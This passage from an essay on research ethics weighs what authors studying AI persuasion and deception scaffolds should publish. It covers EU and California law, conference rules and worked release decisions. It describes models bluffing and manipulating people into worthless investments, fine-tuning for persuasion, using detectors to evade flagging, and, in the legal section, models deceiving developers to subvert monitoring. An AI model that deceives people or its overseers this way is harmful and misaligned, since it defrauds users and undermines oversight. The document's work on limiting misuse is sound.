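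The act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An author who tests a scaffold on volunteers, with small bonuses and an explanation afterwards, would probably be within the research exemption and would be unlikely to cause significant harm anyway. She would still need approval from her university's ethics committee. The research exemption wouldn't cover a reader who later used the scaffold to sell worthless shares.

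### California's frontier AI act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

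The law also covers an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes obtaining property by false pretences.

Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on who is directing the deception. A model that ran a huge investment fraud without supervision could come under the law, but the same fraud might not if a person supervised the model closely. Either kind of fraud would usually be too small to qualify. At $2,000 per person, losses would reach $1 billion only after 500,000 people had paid, and a court would have to accept all those losses as part of one incident.

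The act deals more directly with deception of the developer. It requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count, so a developer can test a model with a bluffing scaffold without having to report every successful lie.

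### Where the rules reach an author

An author who publishes a scaffold has few direct duties under these frameworks and laws. Companies' frameworks bind only the companies, and the European code and the Californian act are addressed to developers of very large models. Under all of them, an outsider's prompt matters mainly as something a competent tester should have tried.

However, some of the rules may apply to her as a customer. If she runs her experiments on a hosted model, she has to follow the provider's terms. OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate people's political views, so a study of political persuasion could put her account at risk unless she has permission.

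She could also become a supplier if she releases a ready-to-run program that profiles people, writes to them and adjusts its approach, because that is probably an AI system. A few paragraphs of instructions in a paper are hardly one. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5. Supplying a system on the market implies some commercial activity, so a university that releases research code probably isn't a supplier, but a company that gives the same program away to attract customers might be.

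Ordinary criminal law also applies, and it considers intent and knowledge. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used that way. A scaffold for Leduc Hold'em is not designed for fraud, but a package tuned to get payments from frightened pensioners might be, even if its author describes it as something else.

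These rules also leave out some releases that are riskier than a prompt. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a small model for persuasion takes far less. Llama-3.1-8B became much more persuasive with the help of a reward model, but training the original model took less than a tenth of the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a hundredth of California's threshold.

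## Choosing what to release and when to hold back

Most authors have no framework or law that determines what they should release, so they have to judge each part of a paper themselves. A part is worth withholding only if leaving it out would hinder misusers more than honest readers.

### What each part is worth, and to whom

| Part | What a reader needs it for | What a misuser gains | What withholding it costs |
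|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that the technique works | Knowing that the risk exists | A reason to try it | Nobody outside the project can prepare |
| Measurements | Judging the size of the effect | Knowing which version to choose | Readers have to trust the claim |
| Description of the method | Understanding and criticising it | Enough to write his own version, if he has some skill | Readers can't tell why it works |
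| Exact prompts | Repeating the experiment | A few hours saved | A failed replication proves little |
| Running code | Repeating it cheaply and finding bugs | The whole tool, with little skill needed | Replication takes days or weeks |
| Conversation logs | Checking how the author counted deception | Examples of what worked on real people | Nobody can check the counts |
| Tuned components | Testing defences against the strongest version | Something he probably couldn't build | Others have to repeat the training |

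Withholding the exact prompts is usually a poor choice. If the technique is short, readers can recreate the prompt from a description. Anyone who learns that the most persuasive political prompt asked for facts and evidence can write that prompt in a minute. Even if the technique is long, withholding the wording hinders replication more than fraud.

Conversation logs can do more than any prompt to make a model persuasive if the author also releases data on how each person's opinion changed. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations, the models did not become significantly more persuasive. The same models did improve with a reward model that also learned from each person's change of opinion.

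The scarce part therefore seems to be text paired with outcomes. An author could publish each conversation's outcome, length, prompt and number of claims, but withhold most of the text. Other researchers could then reproduce most of the statistics, while a fraudster would have too little text to train a reward model. The author would still need to release a sample of the text so that others could check the claim counts.

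The models trained by imitation were also about 5 points more accurate than before. Releasing their weights would probably have done little harm, even though the researchers had trained them to persuade.

Detectors need the same scrutiny. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to look for manipulative tactics could help a provider monitor conversations, but a manipulator could also use it to check his drafts and send only those it doesn't flag. He would discard few of them, because the judge wouldn't flag most of the manipulative model's replies.

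### What authors have released

In practice, authors have leaned towards openness.

| | Suspicion-Agent | Google DeepMind's manipulation study | The 2025 political experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Extracts in the paper, the rest promised | Prompts for simulated participants in an appendix | Full text in the supplement |
| Code | Promised, with a link to a repository | Public chat platform | Public |
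| Records | Public records of its games | Release of data planned | Public "replication materials" |
| Tuned components | None | None | Reward model trained through OpenAI's service |

Guo and colleagues printed extracts from their prompts, marked "Incomplete", and said that their code repository would contain the rest. They probably shortened the prompts to save space, since the extracts include the instructions for second-order reasoning. The team also released its game records so that others could examine GPT-4's abilities and perhaps fine-tune smaller models. Sharing records for fine-tuning is harmless when they come from a card game, but sharing records of successful fraud would help people build a model tuned for persuasion.

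Google DeepMind's position is less clear. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced that the company was publicly releasing all the materials needed to run human studies with the same method, in the hope of protecting people and advancing the field. The paper's appendices include the arguments on the cards, the invented petitions and investment funds, the survey questions and definitions of the eight tactics. They also include prompts for simulated participants with different levels of expertise and resistance.

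None of the 18 appendices is devoted to the manipulative instructions, and the main text describes only their purpose. King's promise, taken literally, covers the instructions too, because nobody can repeat the comparison exactly without them. Withholding them would offer little protection, since anyone could turn the definitions of the tactics into instructions. Akbulut and colleagues were more tentative about their data, saying they aimed to release it so that others could evaluate more models.

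Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that all their code and replication materials were public, and that the supplement contained the full text of their persuasion prompts. They also warned that people with little computing power could use such techniques to build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. They don't say in the paper's discussion whether that concern affected what they released.

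Publishing the prompts was easy to defend because the best one just asks for facts. The reward model was a more serious matter, but the team had trained it by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which doesn't let customers download the weights. Someone with the conversations and the opinion scores could still train a replacement, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on whether "replication materials" includes both. The phrase doesn't make that clear, so an author should list exactly what such a phrase covers.

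### What conferences ask

Conferences ask about misuse, but their questions fit models and datasets better than prompts. After NeurIPS introduced its impact statement, another large AI conference, ICLR, followed with a code of ethics for 2021, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted. By 2025, the main venues had these rules:

| Venue in 2025 | On misuse | On sharing |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist asks about harmful effects, and about safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse | Encourages code and data, but doesn't require them |
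| ICML | Requires an impact statement, though a stock sentence is often enough | Encourages code |
| ACL conferences | A checklist asks whether the paper discusses risks | Asks about the licences and intended use of software and data |
| USENIX Security | Requires a discussion of ethics | Expects authors to share by default and to justify exceptions |

None of these rules singles out prompts that someone could misuse. NeurIPS gave language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of risky releases, so an author could reasonably conclude that the question about safeguards didn't apply to her scaffold. Conferences revise their rules every year, so she should read the call for the year she submits.

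The USENIX Security rule suits scaffolds best because it requires authors to explain each thing they withhold. Researchers could also adopt a proposal from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute to publish their expected results, including the social effects, before they start. They could include a release plan in the same document, because an author who has just found a large effect is in a poor position to decide calmly whether to publish it.

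### When holding back is worth it

Holding back part of a paper makes sense when that part meets four conditions, each of which an author can check: it has a large measured effect on people, others would struggle to reinvent it, it works on open models, and nobody can yet defend against it.

1. She should compare the effect with that of the best public prompt, not with a plain instruction. The lower end of the 95% interval should still be large enough to matter.

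2. She should time a competent programmer who tries to rebuild the technique from the general idea. For running code, she should also ask whether someone who can't program could get an equivalent elsewhere.

3. She should run the technique on the best open model available, and repeat the test shortly before publication.

4. She should ask providers and banks whether they can already blunt the technique, and if not, how long they would need.

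A researcher should publish part of a prompt if its effect is small or others could easily reinvent it, because withholding it would prevent little harm. If the part works only on hosted models, warning the providers and delaying publication by a few weeks will usually be enough. If a defence is a few months away, the researcher can wait for it before publishing.

### A poker scaffold

Suppose an author has built a second-order scaffold for Leduc Hold'em. With it, a current reasoning model makes more successful bluffs and wins slightly more chips, but she hasn't tested the scaffold on people.

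She should publish all of it immediately, including the exact prompts, the code and the game records. Similar scaffolds have been public since 2023, and her records contain no human responses. The missing human test doesn't change the decision. Suppose that the scaffold would in fact raise fraudsters' success rate by 5 percentage points, the high value in the earlier fraud example, and that they would have found something similar within a week. Publication would then add

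1,000 × 5% × 5% × $2,000 × 0.25 = $1,250

of harm. A test on people would cost about £11,000. With 100,000 attempts a month the harm would be $125,000 and the test might be worth its cost, but only if 5% of those attempts really depended on her paper, and the true share is probably much smaller.

The paper should say that the researcher tested bluffing only in a game and has no evidence about whether it works on people. If she presented the scaffold as a tool for manipulation, it would get more attention from fraudsters than her results justify. If she later adapts it for bargaining with people and it works, she will need to assess that version separately.

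### A pipeline that profiles people

Suppose another author has built a program that profiles people from their public posts and adapts its approach as they reply. He tests it on volunteers who have agreed to let it read their posts. He has 900 of them talk to the program and another 900 talk to a model with the facts prompt. Both systems try to persuade the volunteers to put a bonus into a worthless fund, and he repays the money afterwards.

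All the results here are invented. The model with the facts prompt persuades 10% of its group and the pipeline persuades 18%, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11. On the best open model, the difference is 7 points. A programmer who knows only the general idea builds a similar program in four days, but after a month it still does no better than the facts prompt. The original works better because it has rules for matching an approach to a person, which the author developed through trials on thousands of earlier volunteers. Banks tell him they have no specific defence and would need three months to adapt their payment warnings.

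All four conditions hold, so some restraint is justified. To choose its form, he can estimate the harm from people who would start a fraud only because of his paper. Suppose releasing the finished program would lead to 500 new attempts a month, while publishing only a description would lead to 50. Suppose also that 5% of attempts succeed, each causing a $2,000 loss, and that others will release an equivalent program in six months whatever he does.

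| Release | New attempts per month | Months before an equivalent appears | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 500 | 6 | $300,000 |
| Everything in three months | 500 | 3 | $150,000 |
| Description now, no code | 50 | 6 | $30,000 |
| Description in three months, no code | 50 | 3 | $15,000 |

Here, withholding the code prevents much more harm than the delay does, because it stops people who would never have built the program themselves. The delay also gives the banks three months to prepare, a benefit the table omits. Its drawback is that other researchers and smaller companies learn about the problem later.

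The author should therefore warn the main model providers, banks and social networks straight away, and give them the measurements, sample conversations and enough of the program to test their defences. After 90 days, a common deadline in software security, he should publish the claim, the measurements and a general description, whether or not the companies have acted. Without a fixed date, a slow company could delay the paper indefinitely.

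He should withhold the code, the matching rules, the tuned prompts and any text paired with outcomes. The volunteers' posts and profiles should stay private in any case. Researchers could apply for access to the rest. He should review the restriction every six months, because once an equivalent program is public, withholding his own will mostly inconvenience people trying to check his work.

If he offers access on request, he should publish the criteria, promise an answer within a set time, and have someone outside the project hear appeals, rather than just put an email address at the end of the paper. He could run the program for people who only want to test a defence and send them the results, so that they never hold a copy. Copies can leak, and a password like the one Meta used for Cicero's weights can't prevent that.

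He can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of the withheld files. If he releases the files later, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that he hasn't changed them. The hash doesn't show whether the program works, so peer reviewers should still examine the original files in confidence.

### The case against even this much restraint

Whoever decides who gets access may be biased, overcautious or a competitor. Expert panels don't remove this problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supports such panels but also recommends keeping records of the papers that reviewers reject as too risky, with details such as the authors' institutions. These records would at least let others check whether reviewers were treating small universities more harshly than large companies.

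Access would probably be unequal even with fair criteria. A well-known laboratory can show that it has secure computers and a good reason to ask. A doctoral student in a country with little AI research may have a better idea for a defence but no way to prove that she is trustworthy. A large developer can also build its own version of a withheld pipeline, while an independent auditor who wants to check that developer's claims may not be able to afford one. Withholding a pipeline to hinder criminals could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of companies.

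Withholding code for safety can also give false reassurance. Readers may assume that the danger is under control, and banks may put off building a defence, even though a skilled group can work from the paper's description. If the claimed gain of 8 points came from a programming error, outsiders would have trouble finding it without the code, and governments might respond to a capability that doesn't exist.

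These objections are strong enough to rule out withholding prompts by default, so most prompt papers should be open. They are weaker against temporarily restricting one unusually effective program, provided that independent researchers can repeat the main experiment. If the author can't arrange that replication, he should be much less confident in the measurements that led him to withhold the program.

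### Mistakes that defeat the purpose

The most common mistake is to withhold a prompt while describing it fully. An author removes a page of instructions from the appendix, but the methods section still lists every step in order and what the model should consider at each one. A fraudster can paste that section into a language model and ask it to write the prompt, so withholding the prompt makes replication harder and prevents almost no misuse. The prompt is usually safe to publish if its full description is, and a dangerous prompt needs a less detailed description as well.

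Conversation logs can reveal a withheld prompt. They often include the model's instructions, and the model may repeat them in its written reasoning. Even when the instructions don't appear in the logs, outputs that always follow the same steps show how the prompt is organised. Before releasing logs, an author can ask a colleague to try to reconstruct the removed material from them.

Some authors may also withhold the wrong material. A team might refuse to share a few sentences of instructions but publish thousands of conversations along with how much each person paid.

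Authors have to decide what to release before the first upload, while the repository is still private and the providers have time to reply. By the time a conference asks about misuse, the paper may have been online for months with a link to the code. Deleting a file from a public repository doesn't remove it from the repository's history or from other people's copies.
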